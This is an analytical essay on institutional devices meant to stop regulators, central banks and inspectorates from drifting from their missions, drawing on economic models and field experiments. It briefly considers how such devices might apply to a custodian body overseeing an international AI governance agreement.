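# Institutional design devices for keeping guardian bodies true to their mission

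## Guardian bodies, mission drift and the devices meant to prevent it

A guardian body is an institution whose main task is to prevent or contain a specified serious harm. Nuclear regulators guard against reactor accidents, drug agencies against unsafe medicines, central banks against high inflation and treaty inspectorates against hidden weapons programmes. Most of these harms come rarely or build up slowly, so in an ordinary year voters and ministers have little reason to think about them. Their rarity also makes it hard to tell whether a guardian body still works. A nuclear regulator that stopped checking reactors properly ten years ago can still have a clean accident record.

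Mission drift is a lasting gap between what a body's founders set it up to do and what it does, without an open decision to change its task. The term is most common in research on social enterprises, which pursue social aims by commercial means. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a break that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. That definition is too narrow for guardian bodies, because outsiders may not perceive the worst drift. The sociologist Robert Merton's concept of goal displacement, which Tremblay Boire (2014) compares with mission drift, fits better. In goal displacement, people transfer their attachment from the organisation's aims to the details of its rules. Grimes and colleagues also argue that drift can help an organisation adapt. Guardian bodies do have to adapt, since one that keeps applying old rules to a new technology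 may stop serving its purpose.

The US offshore oil regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), is a well-documented case of drift, in which safety lost priority without any announcement. MMS enforced safety rules on drilling rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue, so it was only partly a guardian body. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* puts its staff at roughly 1,600 across the three jobs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created to investigate, concluded that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had pushed MMS toward production and away from safety over many years.

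An executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, as Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports. According to a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the resulting overhaul included 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter questioned whether the NRC had weighed their combined effect on safety. Whatever that effect turns out to be, the overhaul is not drift, because it follows a published order, which is an open decision. Drift would begin if the NRC in practice did less for safety than its statute still requires.

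### Five routes of drift

Capture is drift toward the interests of those the body oversees. People allege it far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that a finding of capture requires a contestable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and evidence that the industry intended and worked for that shift with enough effect to explain much of it. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency and policy.

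In an 1892 letter that scholars have quoted ever since, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a commission would increasingly favor the railways as it aged. The letter does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for evidence of capture, because it contains a prediction by an interested party and does not show that the commission behaved that way. The evidence from offshore drilling is stronger. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented safety management system, but the industry opposed it, and the rule arrived only in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

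Political interference is pressure from people in government to make the body's decisions serve short-term aims. Central banks are the standard example, since a government facing an election gains from low interest rates now, while the inflation comes later. Interference and capture can work together. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) once proposed collecting more data on offshore incidents but dropped the idea after the White House budget office sided with the industry's complaints about cost.

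A body can also drift from its mission because it lacks funding. According to the National Commission, the MMS budget for leasing, environmental and regulatory work shrank or stayed flat over twenty years in which deepwater production boomed. Control over funding can also be used to interfere with a body's work. In the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, 88 percent received their budgets one year at a time.

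Years without an accident also weaken attention. The National Commission blamed a "culture of complacency" in government as well as industry. Complacency can also erode protections put in place after a disaster. The Obama administration split offshore leasing and safety into separate bureaus after 2010, but *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Department rejoined them in July 2026. Lawmakers quoted in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, fear the loss of a firewall between development and safety. The energy lawyer Jim Noe, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), calls the merger a long-discussed efficiency measure and denies that it resulted from oil industry pressure. It is too early to judge the merger's effect on safety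 from the accident record.

A guardian body can also drift toward excessive caution. The public blames an official who approves a dangerous reactor or drug but seldom hears of one who delays a good one, so a body may come to protect itself at the expense of the people it serves. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, defended its autonomy in June 2026 while saying that soaring demand for power obliges regulators to license reactors faster. Excessive caution complicates the remedies for drift, because a device that shields a body from pressure also shields it from justified complaints that it is too slow.

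### The devices

Insulated funding is income that does not depend on a yearly vote by politicians, such as a levy on the regulated industry. It helps protect a guardian body from loss of funding and budget threats, but makes its income depend on the firms it oversees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, is funded by charges to those banks. Industry fees do not always provide this insulation. The Federal Communications Commission recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still votes on its budget each year.

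Staggered terms are fixed terms of office that end in different years. They counter political interference by preventing any single government from filling all the seats at once. The seven members of the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026).

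A long term gives little protection if the president can end it at will, as he now often can in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of Federal Trade Commission members (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day it upheld the Federal Reserve's protection by five votes to four, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes as the only exception so far to the general rule. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics saying that the president could use the *Slaughter* ruling against the NRC.

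A cooling-off period bars officials from working or lobbying for certain employers for a time after they leave office. It is meant to prevent capture through the "revolving door", in which officials may favour a firm they supervise because they hope for a well-paid job there. Senior examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, must wait a year before joining a bank they recently examined.

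In outside peer review, experts from comparable bodies examine a body's work on a schedule. The device is a remedy for fading attention because the reviewers may notice habits that the body's own staff no longer see. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear organisation, arranged such a review of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010.

A sunset clause ends a body or power on a set date unless legislators expressly renew it. The required review should help against both inattention and excessive caution, but the clause also lets the body's opponents end it by blocking the renewal vote. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality is subject to a sunset clause, with renewal normally due every twelve years.

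An inspector general is an official who audits and investigates a body from within and also reports to someone outside it. The NRC has one, who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's chair. This brings capture and neglect to the attention of people who can act on them, but does not require those people to act.

An internal challenge unit is a team whose job is to attack the conclusions or test the defences of the body it belongs to. Israel's military intelligence set one up after failing to foresee the attack of October 1973. The device counters complacency, provided that leaders listen to the team.

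Publishing deliberations means releasing the minutes, transcripts or votes behind a decision. This makes it riskier for members to give way to private pressure from industry or ministers, but it may also make them more guarded in what they say. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee releases minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years.

### Legal and actual independence

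Several of these devices work by making a body independent. Legal independence is the protection from outside control written in a body's statute, while actual independence is the freedom from outside control it has in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe how to score each. Researchers score legal independence by checking the statute for how long the head serves, whether the term is renewable, who appoints and can dismiss the head, who can overturn the body's decisions, where its budget comes from and what powers it holds. They score actual independence by looking at conduct, such as how often staff move to and from politics or industry, how partisan appointments are, and how much outsiders influence the budget and regulation.

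A regulator's scores for legal and actual independence can differ. Gilardi and Maggetti report that, among 16 European regulators, legal independence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Sweden's competition authority was more independent than its statute would suggest, and the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. Sixteen cases are too few to establish the size of the relationship, but they are enough to show that legal independence does not guarantee actual independence.

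Small drafting choices may explain part of the gap. The *Regulatory Agencies Report* (2009), which surveyed 175 regulators in 88 countries, found that the typical head served a fixed five-year term that the appointing politicians could renew. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please them. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* found that independent panels take part in choosing leaders at only 46 percent of regulators.

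In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) explain that the case for independent agencies assumes that legal independence leads to actual independence, which changes decisions, which change outcomes. A study that compares statutes directly with outcomes tests all of these links at once. If it finds no effect, the device may be useless, or politicians may have ignored the law.

### What would count as a measurable record

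A device's record can be measured when someone has defined the outcome it should improve, when bodies or periods with the device can be compared with those without it, and when enough time has passed for drift to appear, which usually takes years.

The outcome is hard to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, concedes that there are no agreed measures or warning signs of capture, and suggests defining the public interest by statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably where a statute names one harm, but badly for a body like MMS, whose governing law set both rapid development and safety as goals.

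Comparisons can also mislead, because governments tend to adopt devices after a scandal. Everyone in the offshore oil industry had reason to take more care after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, so a fall in accidents would not by itself show that splitting the regulator helped. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, which is a change in rules or circumstances that they did not arrange and that affects some people or periods but not others.

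The main difficulty in testing these devices is that the harms they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose a harm occurs once in forty years on average and a device halves that rate. A regulator without the device has a 61 percent chance of going twenty years without the harm, compared with 78 percent for a regulator with it, so twenty years without the harm is weak evidence that the device works. Detecting the halving by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,800 regulator-years with the device and as many without. Around thirty countries run nuclear power stations. If half their regulators adopted the device tomorrow, collecting that much data would take about 120 years.

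Researchers therefore measure something more frequent than the harm a guardian body is meant to prevent. For central banks they use inflation, for bank supervisors the share of loans that borrowers fail to repay, and for drug agencies the number of medicines withdrawn after approval. Inflation is the least troubling of these measures because most central banks' task is to hold it down. Drug withdrawals are ambiguous because a high count may reflect careless approval or careful monitoring afterwards. The count also leaves out patients who waited too long for a useful drug.

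Stand-ins can also mislead. The National Commission found that the United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, and it suspected that many injuries went unreported. Ranking regulators by reported injuries alone would have put MMS first for safety. A result based on a stand-in is only as reliable as the link between the stand-in and the harm, and nobody has been able to check that link for the rarest harms.

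### The case of an AI settlement

An AI settlement is a lasting agreement among states or companies on how advanced AI may be built and used. It might limit the computing power that goes into a single system, require tests before release or forbid certain uses. Its custodian is the body that the parties appoint to keep the agreement in force, for instance by inspecting data centres and investigating suspected breaches. Such a body would be exposed to every route of mission drift. The companies it oversees could outbid it for staff. Governments would be tempted to ask for exceptions, and parties would have a reason to leave if it refused too often. If it succeeded, years without a crisis would make it look unnecessary. Unlike a national regulator, a custodian set up by treaty would also have no single legislature with the power to repair it.

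No custodian has yet guarded such a settlement for long enough to have a record, so the evidence must come from other fields, and it varies in strength. Theory predicts which device should fail under which pressure, and those predictions can be tested against data. Experiments in which researchers assign devices at random give the cleanest comparisons, but they are scarce because governments do not randomly assign safeguards to bodies such as nuclear regulators. Natural experiments are the closest substitute in real institutions. Comparisons across countries cover more bodies and longer periods, but countries that write strong statutes differ in many other ways from those that do not. Official performance records, such as inspectors general's tallies of money saved, usually lack any comparison with a body that has no such device. Case histories can show how drift happened inside one institution,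 but not how often it happens. Most of the available evidence on AI bodies consists of founding documents, which show only what the designers chose.

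## What theory predicts each device will do

### Delegating to someone stricter

Economists worked out the formal case for an independent guardian on central banks, where the temptation to relax is easy to write down. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a policymaker the following cost to minimise in each period:

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

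Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much the policymaker minds inflation, and b measures the gain from creating more of it than people expected. Such a surprise can raise output for a while, and it shrinks the real value of government debt.

A policymaker who takes expectations as given will choose inflation of b/a, where the harm from slightly more inflation equals the gain. People can work this out and expect b/a, so the inflation does not surprise them and output does not rise. This leaves only the loss from inflation, b²/2a. With a = 1 and b = 4, inflation is 4 percent and the loss is 8. A promise of zero inflation would reduce the loss to 0 if it were binding, but the policymaker has a reason to break it. If people believed the promise, 4 percent inflation would produce a loss of −8, which is 8 better than keeping the promise.

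Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A central banker who gives inflation a weight of a = 4 chooses inflation of 1 percent. Society's loss, measured at its weight of a = 1, falls from 8 to 0.5.

Rogoff showed that a strict delegate makes employment swing too much when supply shocks are large, so the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. In a small variant of the model, the penalty for missing an output target rises with the square of the miss, and the target is set so that average inflation is again 4 percent with a = 1 and 1 percent with a = 4. Suppose a shock would cut output by 10 points if the central bank did nothing. The banker with a = 1 lets inflation rise by 5 points and output fall by 5. The stricter delegate lets inflation rise by 2 and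 output fall by 8. With these invented numbers, society does better with the delegate as long as the typical shock stays below about 9 points.

The argument applies only partly to other guardian bodies. In the monetary model, leniency gains nothing because the public expects it, but a government that rushes a reactor licence does get electricity sooner. The case for a strict nuclear regulator is instead that governments may care too little about an accident that would probably happen under a successor. As in the monetary model, an official chosen for strictness will handle badly the cases where strictness is a mistake.

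### How quickly a government can fill a board

A strict delegate helps only while in office. On a board of n seats with evenly staggered terms of T years, n·k/T terms expire in k years. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, so 7 × 4/14 = 2 terms expire during a four-year presidency, a minority of the board. This matches the Federal Reserve's own account, in which one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. The Federal Trade Commission typically has five members, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, and they serve seven years, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). Over four years, 5 × 4/7, or nearly three, of their terms expire, and three seats are a majority of the commission.

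A government that lasts k years replaces a share k/T of a board whose members serve staggered T-year terms, whatever the board's size. Adding seats therefore doesn't protect the board, and only longer terms do. A government wins a majority once it has lasted a little over half a term, so a president who serves eight years can appoint most of the Federal Reserve Board even though its terms last 14 years.

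Those sums assume that members stay to the end. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) notes that governors often fill the remainder of someone else's term. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, part of the reason for the turnover is that many governors have been tenured academics who could leave their universities for only two or three years. The protection therefore depends on how long members actually serve on average. If the average is seven years, four of the seven seats open up during one presidency, and the protection is gone. Early departures also weaken independence because a governor who has finished a predecessor's term can be appointed to another, unlike one who has served a full term, and so has a reason to please the president.

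If the president can dismiss members freely, all n seats are available on the first day and T no longer matters. After the *Slaughter* ruling, most American commissions are probably now in that position. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the ruling's logic extends to the boards that oversee labour relations, civil service appeals and consumer product safety. The Congressional Research Service describes substitutes that Congress could still try, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto. A president could still dismiss the minority members, but the commission could not act until someone replaced them. That paralysis can protect the public from activities that need approval first, such as building a reactor, but not from harms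 that the regulator must act to stop, such as an unsafe drug already on the market.

### What officials do when others are watching

Members with secure seats still care about their reputations. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) summarizes Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which an official's results equal talent plus effort. Nobody knows how talented the official is, including the official. Future employers infer talent from results, so the official works harder to look more able. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it, but the official still does the work. Economists call this the discipline effect.

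The incentive is strongest for newcomers because observers have the least evidence about them. Suppose each meeting reveals the same amount about a member's talent. If observers already have one meeting's worth of evidence, the next meeting counts for half of their judgement; if they have nineteen, it counts for a twentieth. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) study the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish transcripts. For this reason, they expected publication to change new members' behaviour more than veterans'.

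According to Tirole, career concerns motivate officials when outsiders can see their performance, performance reveals something about ability, officials care about the future, and proving their ability is not too burdensome. Guardian bodies often fail the first condition. For example, when a nuclear inspector's diligence prevents an accident, outsiders have no visible result to judge.

An official with two tasks may therefore drop one of them entirely. Once observers expect neglect, they draw no conclusions from results on that task, so the official has no reason to work on it. Tirole's example is a US Justice Department lawyer whose superiors count the cases won, and who pays little attention to whether the cases made economic sense as a result. The Minerals Management Service fits the pattern because lease revenue came in every year, while a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon almost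 never happened. Tirole suggests that a clear goal written into law can steer officials toward the right task, which is an argument for giving a guardian body only one task.

Being watched can also make judgement worse. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an expert decided and seeing how the decision turned out. In his numerical example, adapted here to drug examiners, half the drugs are dangerous and half the examiners are able. An able examiner always recognises a dangerous drug but can only guess about a safe one, while a poor examiner guesses every time.

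Suppose outsiders see both the recommendation and the outcome, and believe that examiners report honestly. They put the chance that an examiner is able at two-thirds after a correct warning, one-half after a false alarm, and zero after a missed danger. A warning can never look worse than an all-clear, so examiners stop reporting honestly. In the end they all give the same answer whatever they find, and are right half the time. If outsiders learn only whether the recommendation proved right, examiners do best by following their own judgement, and are right five times in eight.

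Prat's result supports publishing outcomes and keeping individual positions private. This is hard to apply to a body that guards against a rare harm, because the outcome may take decades to appear and, until then, the body may have only the positions to publish.

Committees distort decisions in a different way. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model two experts deciding on a project that initially looks bad and deserves approval only if both find evidence for it. Able experts always read the evidence correctly, so if the two disagree, at least one of them is not able. Members therefore have a reason to present a united front. They also have a reason to approve the project, because approval suggests that they agreed, while rejection may mean that they did not. If each member has an even chance of being able, the formulas in Renes and Visser's *Strategic Expert Committees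 and the Markets That Assess Them* (2024) imply that approval raises the public's estimate of that chance to 60 percent and rejection lowers it to about 45 percent.

The model predicts a bias toward the unconventional decision, which is approval in a body that refuses by default and a ban in one that permits by default. Laboratory support for the model is mixed. Renes and Visser found that evaluators thought better of committees that approved, but members paid for a good reputation approved against conflicting evidence no more often than members who were not.

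The direction of the distortion also depends on what experts know about themselves. Hansen and colleagues point to models in which experts who know their own ability take contrarian positions to look confident. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) predicts that members who must publish transcripts will hold the real discussion beforehand, somewhere else. The transcript could then show complete agreement and reveal very little about how the committee reached its decision.

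### Waiting before joining the industry

The hope of a job in industry is also a career concern, and a cooling-off period makes such a job worth less. Suppose the job is worth 100 to an official on leaving. A strict official has a 50 percent chance of an offer and a lenient one has a 70 percent chance, so leniency raises the expected value of the job by 20. If leniency also carries an expected penalty of 15, the official is better off being lenient. If a cooling-off period cuts the value of the job to 70, leniency adds only 14, which is less than the penalty, so the official is better off being strict.

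The same cut discourages recruits, because it lowers the value of a later job from 50 to 35 for someone who intends to be strict. An engineer who must give up 40 in salary to join the agency would have accepted before the cut but now declines. The agency could still recruit that engineer by paying slightly more than 5 extra, so a cooling-off period needs a pay rise to go with it. An agency that cannot raise pay may end up with officials who are loyal but understand the industry less well.

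The model also assumes that firms reward leniency, but they may reward skill instead. Tirole suggests that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission may emphasise the legal side of their cases to impress law firms. A long wait before officials can join a firm would weaken the motive to show skill as well as the motive to be lenient.

Firms gain most from an official's favour when the official knows something that the public does not. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont traced capture to this advantage in information. In their account, an interest group has more influence when it gains from officials keeping quiet, as a company with a dangerous product does, than when it gains from disclosure. Their remedy is to give officials less discretion and more fixed rules, which leaves less for a firm to influence but also stops officials from acting on much of what they know.

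### Rewarding people for disagreeing

Courts have a different lawyer argue each side, and Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is the standard reference for applying this idea to organisations. Tirole's 1993 paper contains an early version. In the model, an agency can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. Searching for evidence for one policy costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x. The agency adopts a policy if it has evidence for that policy only, and changes nothing if it has evidence for both or neither. The agency cannot judge how thorough a search was, so it can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows.

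A single investigator then has a reason to search only one side. With x = 0.6, searching one side leads to a new policy 60 percent of the time. Searching both sides lowers the chance to 48 percent, because the second discovery may cancel the first. Tirole shows that a lone investigator never searches both sides when x is above one-half. With two advocates, the agency can pay each of them K/(x(1−x)) when that advocate's side wins. If the search cost K is 10, each advocate has a 24 percent chance of receiving about 42, so the expected payment just covers the cost.

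Advocates gather more evidence but hide what hurts their side. Tirole warns of stalemate, where the agency changes nothing because one advocate is concealing a discovery and the other has made none. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a similar trade-off with a single adviser, who gathers more information but reveals less of it the further their opinion is from the decision-maker's.

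An internal challenge unit is an advocate for the possibility that its own organisation is wrong. On this theory, it needs its own access to the raw evidence, because the analysts it challenges have reasons to withhold some of it. Its members also need to gain from overturning conclusions. If their promotion depends on the people whose conclusions they attack, the organisation effectively has a single investigator again, with a higher wage bill.

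### Renewal votes and the default

A body with a sunset clause must win every renewal vote to survive. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Ten renewals take 120 years on the twelve-year cycle that Texas uses, but only 50 on a five-year cycle. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten votes, a body needs about a 99 percent chance at each. Even 95 percent is hard to reach where two chambers and a president must all agree. If they decide independently, each must be about 98 percent likely to favour renewal.

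Short commitments provide regular chances to repair the body. Tirole argues that they let a new government undo the bargains of a captured predecessor. They also discourage investment, because a firm will not spend money to cut its costs if the next government can take the savings by lowering the price. Staff face the same problem when they decide whether to spend ten years learning a speciality at an agency that may close in five.

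The effect of a sunset clause depends mainly on what lapses. When the guardian body lapses, its supporters need a majority to renew it, so its opponents can end it by delay. When a permission lapses, the default favours the guardian, because a company must make its case again to keep operating. A guardian body that lapses can also be safe if its closure would hurt its opponents. For example, if the law still banned the sale of unapproved drugs after the drug agency closed, manufacturers would be among the first to ask for the agency's renewal. The designers of an AI settlement could put the burden of renewal on companies by making licences for large training runs expire while keeping the custodian permanent.

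### Who guards the guardians

Someone has to enforce each of these devices, and that person also has interests. The central banker with a = 4 keeps inflation at 1 percent only if the government does not interfere. A government with a = 1 would gain 4.5 by overruling the banker and choosing 4 percent. Independence therefore holds only if the government would lose at least 4.5 by overruling, whether through lost votes, defeats in court or panic in the markets. If the banker aimed for zero inflation, the government would gain 8 by overruling, so stricter guardians need stronger protection. If a war doubled b, the banker would choose 2 percent and the gain from overruling would rise to 18, so a safeguard that has held through decades of calm may never have been tested against a gain that large.

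Barro and Gordon ask whether reputation alone can make a government keep its promises about inflation. In their model, people who see the government break a promise expect high inflation for one period, then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings the government a gain of 8 units this year and a loss of 8 units next year, so it will break the promise if it discounts the future at all. It can credibly promise a low positive rate instead. The lowest such rate is about 0.2 percent if the government values next year's losses at 90 percent of this year's, and about 1.3 percent if it values them at half.

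This works only if people notice the breach, which takes months with inflation but may take decades with lax inspections. Inspectors general and outside reviewers can shorten that delay, but they have careers and employers of their own, so the same problem arises of keeping them true to their mission.

Tirole proposes putting an organisation under masters with opposed aims. In his example, a state company wants to finish an expensive project. A ministry that favours such projects is in charge while costs stay reasonable, but a finance ministry takes over if they do not, so the company has a reason to keep costs down. The arrangement fails if a prime minister overrules both ministries, or if the ministries reach a deal between themselves without asking any concession from the company.

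Any collection of safeguards is also weak if one person can remove them all. If three watchers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if one politician can dismiss all three, the risk of losing them all is at least the chance that this politician wants to dismiss them. Adding an inspector general alongside a board therefore helps little if the same president can remove both. Foreign peer reviewers do not depend on the president, and they provide the comparison that Tirole thinks government monopolies lack. However, reviewers whose own agency will be reviewed next year have a reason to be lenient.

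### Predictions that evidence can test

Some of these models can be true at the same time, so a test that measures only one effect can mislead. For example, publication may lead members to prepare more and to disagree less, and a researcher who counts only dissenting votes would miss the extra preparation.

| Device | What should happen if the theory is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
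| Protection from dismissal | The harm falls on average, but the body copes worse with unusual shocks, and governments override it in emergencies | Bodies that governments can overrule freely do just as well |
| Staggered terms | Decisions change slowly after an election, unless members leave early | Boards with long terms swing as fast as boards with short ones |
| Insulated funding | The body yields less to politicians and more to those who pay the levy | Decisions stay the same after a change in who pays |
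| Cooling-off period | Officials do fewer favours for likely employers, and fewer experts apply at the same pay | Officials just above and just below the pay threshold in US federal rules behave alike |
| Publishing deliberations | New members prepare more and dissent less, and discussion moves elsewhere | Veterans change as much as newcomers |
| Internal challenge unit | Units that gain from overturning a conclusion find more errors | Units with nothing to gain find as many |
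| Sunset clause | Bodies with powerful opponents make concessions as renewal approaches | Their decisions do not change near the deadline |
| Inspector general or peer review | Watchers find more when the body's own masters cannot dismiss them | Watchers whom those masters can dismiss find as much |

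## Experiments with a second reviewer

The simplest check on an official is a second official who looks at the same work. Researchers have been able to test this with random assignment, because an agency can pair up some of its inspectors and leave the rest working alone without changing the law. The best tests come from restaurants, patents, veterans' benefits and banks, where officials make enough decisions for researchers to analyze statistically.

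These tests mostly measure disagreement between reviewers, which is different from drift away from the original standard. Two inspectors may differ because one has grown lax or because they never agreed. If the whole staff has grown lax together, they may not differ at all. A second reviewer slows drift only by holding to the original standard and getting the first official to return to it.

### Food inspectors in Seattle and King County

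The health department of Seattle and King County, in Washington State, oversees about 11,000 food businesses. In 2014 it was planning to put ratings in restaurant windows, but many of its staff doubted that inspectors were consistent enough for the ratings to mean much. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, describes the randomised trial that followed, in which half of the inspectors took part in peer review and the rest worked as before.

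For 16 weeks, each inspector in the first group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The ground rules appear in Elias (2017), *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, a talk by the manager of the county's food programme. Pairs visited full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns to lead. The two inspectors scored the violations separately, then compared their scores. The group met every week to discuss the rules they had disagreed on, and the department used the results to write guidance.

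Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that pairs cited major items differently even when they agreed about the risk to diners. The 60 percent figure may make inspectors seem less consistent than they are, because each inspection covers many items. On a hypothetical form with 25 items, two inspectors who agreed on each item 96 percent of the time would still differ on at least one item in more than 60 percent of inspections.

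The trial also changed how inspectors worked alone. Across more than 28,000 solo inspections by the two groups, peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19 percent. Ho attributes the rise to inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anyone. Because these inspectors moved toward their stricter colleagues, scoring also became more consistent.

This is what one would expect if inspectors drift when they work alone. Elias told Stanford Lawyer that inspectors spend most of their time alone, among people who are not happy to see them. One inspector said working alone makes it easy to get stuck in one way of thinking. Inspectors working in pairs also passed on skills to each other. Three inspectors said they had learned from Ray Solis, a colleague with 18 years on the job, who asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a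 slicer that looked clean but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

Ho cites evidence that nuclear inspectors also differ widely, and can detect anywhere from under 10 percent to over 60 percent of safety violations. If so, pairing them might well bring the least thorough inspectors closer to the rest, although reactors are very different from restaurants.

The trial was smaller than its 28,000 inspections suggest because it randomly assigned inspectors, rather than individual inspections, to groups. All the inspectors came from one county programme, and a few unusual people in either group could have moved the averages. Inspectors also knew they were taking part, which may have made some of them stricter. More citations do not necessarily mean safer food, and Ho and Elias describe the evidence linking inspection scores to outbreaks as mixed.

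Four months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The county liked the results enough to extend peer review to all its inspectors, every month or two, which left no comparison group for a longer test. By Elias's figures, the permanent version takes each inspector only 44 extra hours a year, or about 2 percent of working time.

A later episode in the same department comes closer to testing for drift. The county began posting restaurant ratings in January 2017, when peer review was already standard practice. To check the effect, it hired independent inspectors who recorded risky food handling but gave the restaurants no report. Ho and Elias report that, eighteen months into the rollout, the ratings had not appreciably changed risky practices or illness. But the county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. They had apparently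 become more lenient once a citation could damage a restaurant's public rating.

Peer review did not prevent this, although nobody knows whether leniency would have grown faster without it. Colleagues may miss a shift that affects all of them. Suppose a kitchen has ten violations, and one inspector cites eight while another cites four. When they compare notes, the second has a reason to look harder. If pressure from restaurants leads both to cite only four, they agree and have nothing to discuss. The contractors could detect the change because they did not share the department's habits or incentives. International review missions to nuclear regulators also rely on outsiders, although they usually regulate the same industry at home.

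### Patent examiners and veterans' judges

Outside experts had a weaker effect on patent examiners. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a three-year randomised field experiment in which 336 prominent scientists agreed to comment on US patent applications. The researchers edited the comments to meet the patent office's rules and submitted them. The comments led examiners to search harder, cite more scientific literature and grant fewer of the applications at the first decision. The effects were substantially weaker, and the costs substantially higher, than earlier writing on the idea had led the researchers to expect.

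A lower rate of first-round grants does not prove that decisions are better, and applicants can amend a rejected application and try again. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews experiments on scientific peer review and similarly finds clearer evidence that people change their behaviour than that they judge better. Boudreau also finds signs that peer review is more dependable at weeding out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. That is encouraging for guardian bodies, whose main job is often to stop the worst cases.

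The patent experiment tested a remedy for missing knowledge, which is a different problem from losing sight of a purpose. A chemist's comment can help an examiner who wants to apply the law properly but has not read the relevant chemistry, while one who has come to see quick approval as the job can ignore it. King County's inspectors had to explain their scores to a colleague who had been in the same kitchen, which may be part of why they changed more.

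A second reviewer achieved almost nothing at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the board sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. With so many cases, the study would probably have detected a real benefit.

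Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design. It was supposed to reduce reversals, but it also produced the board's official accuracy rate, and the two aims conflicted. Attorneys who flagged more errors would have helped veterans while making the board look worse. According to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, when it raised its output by 62 percent. The article disputes the accuracy figure. Congress's audit office, GAO, later found that the board had still not fully assessed what caused its common errors.

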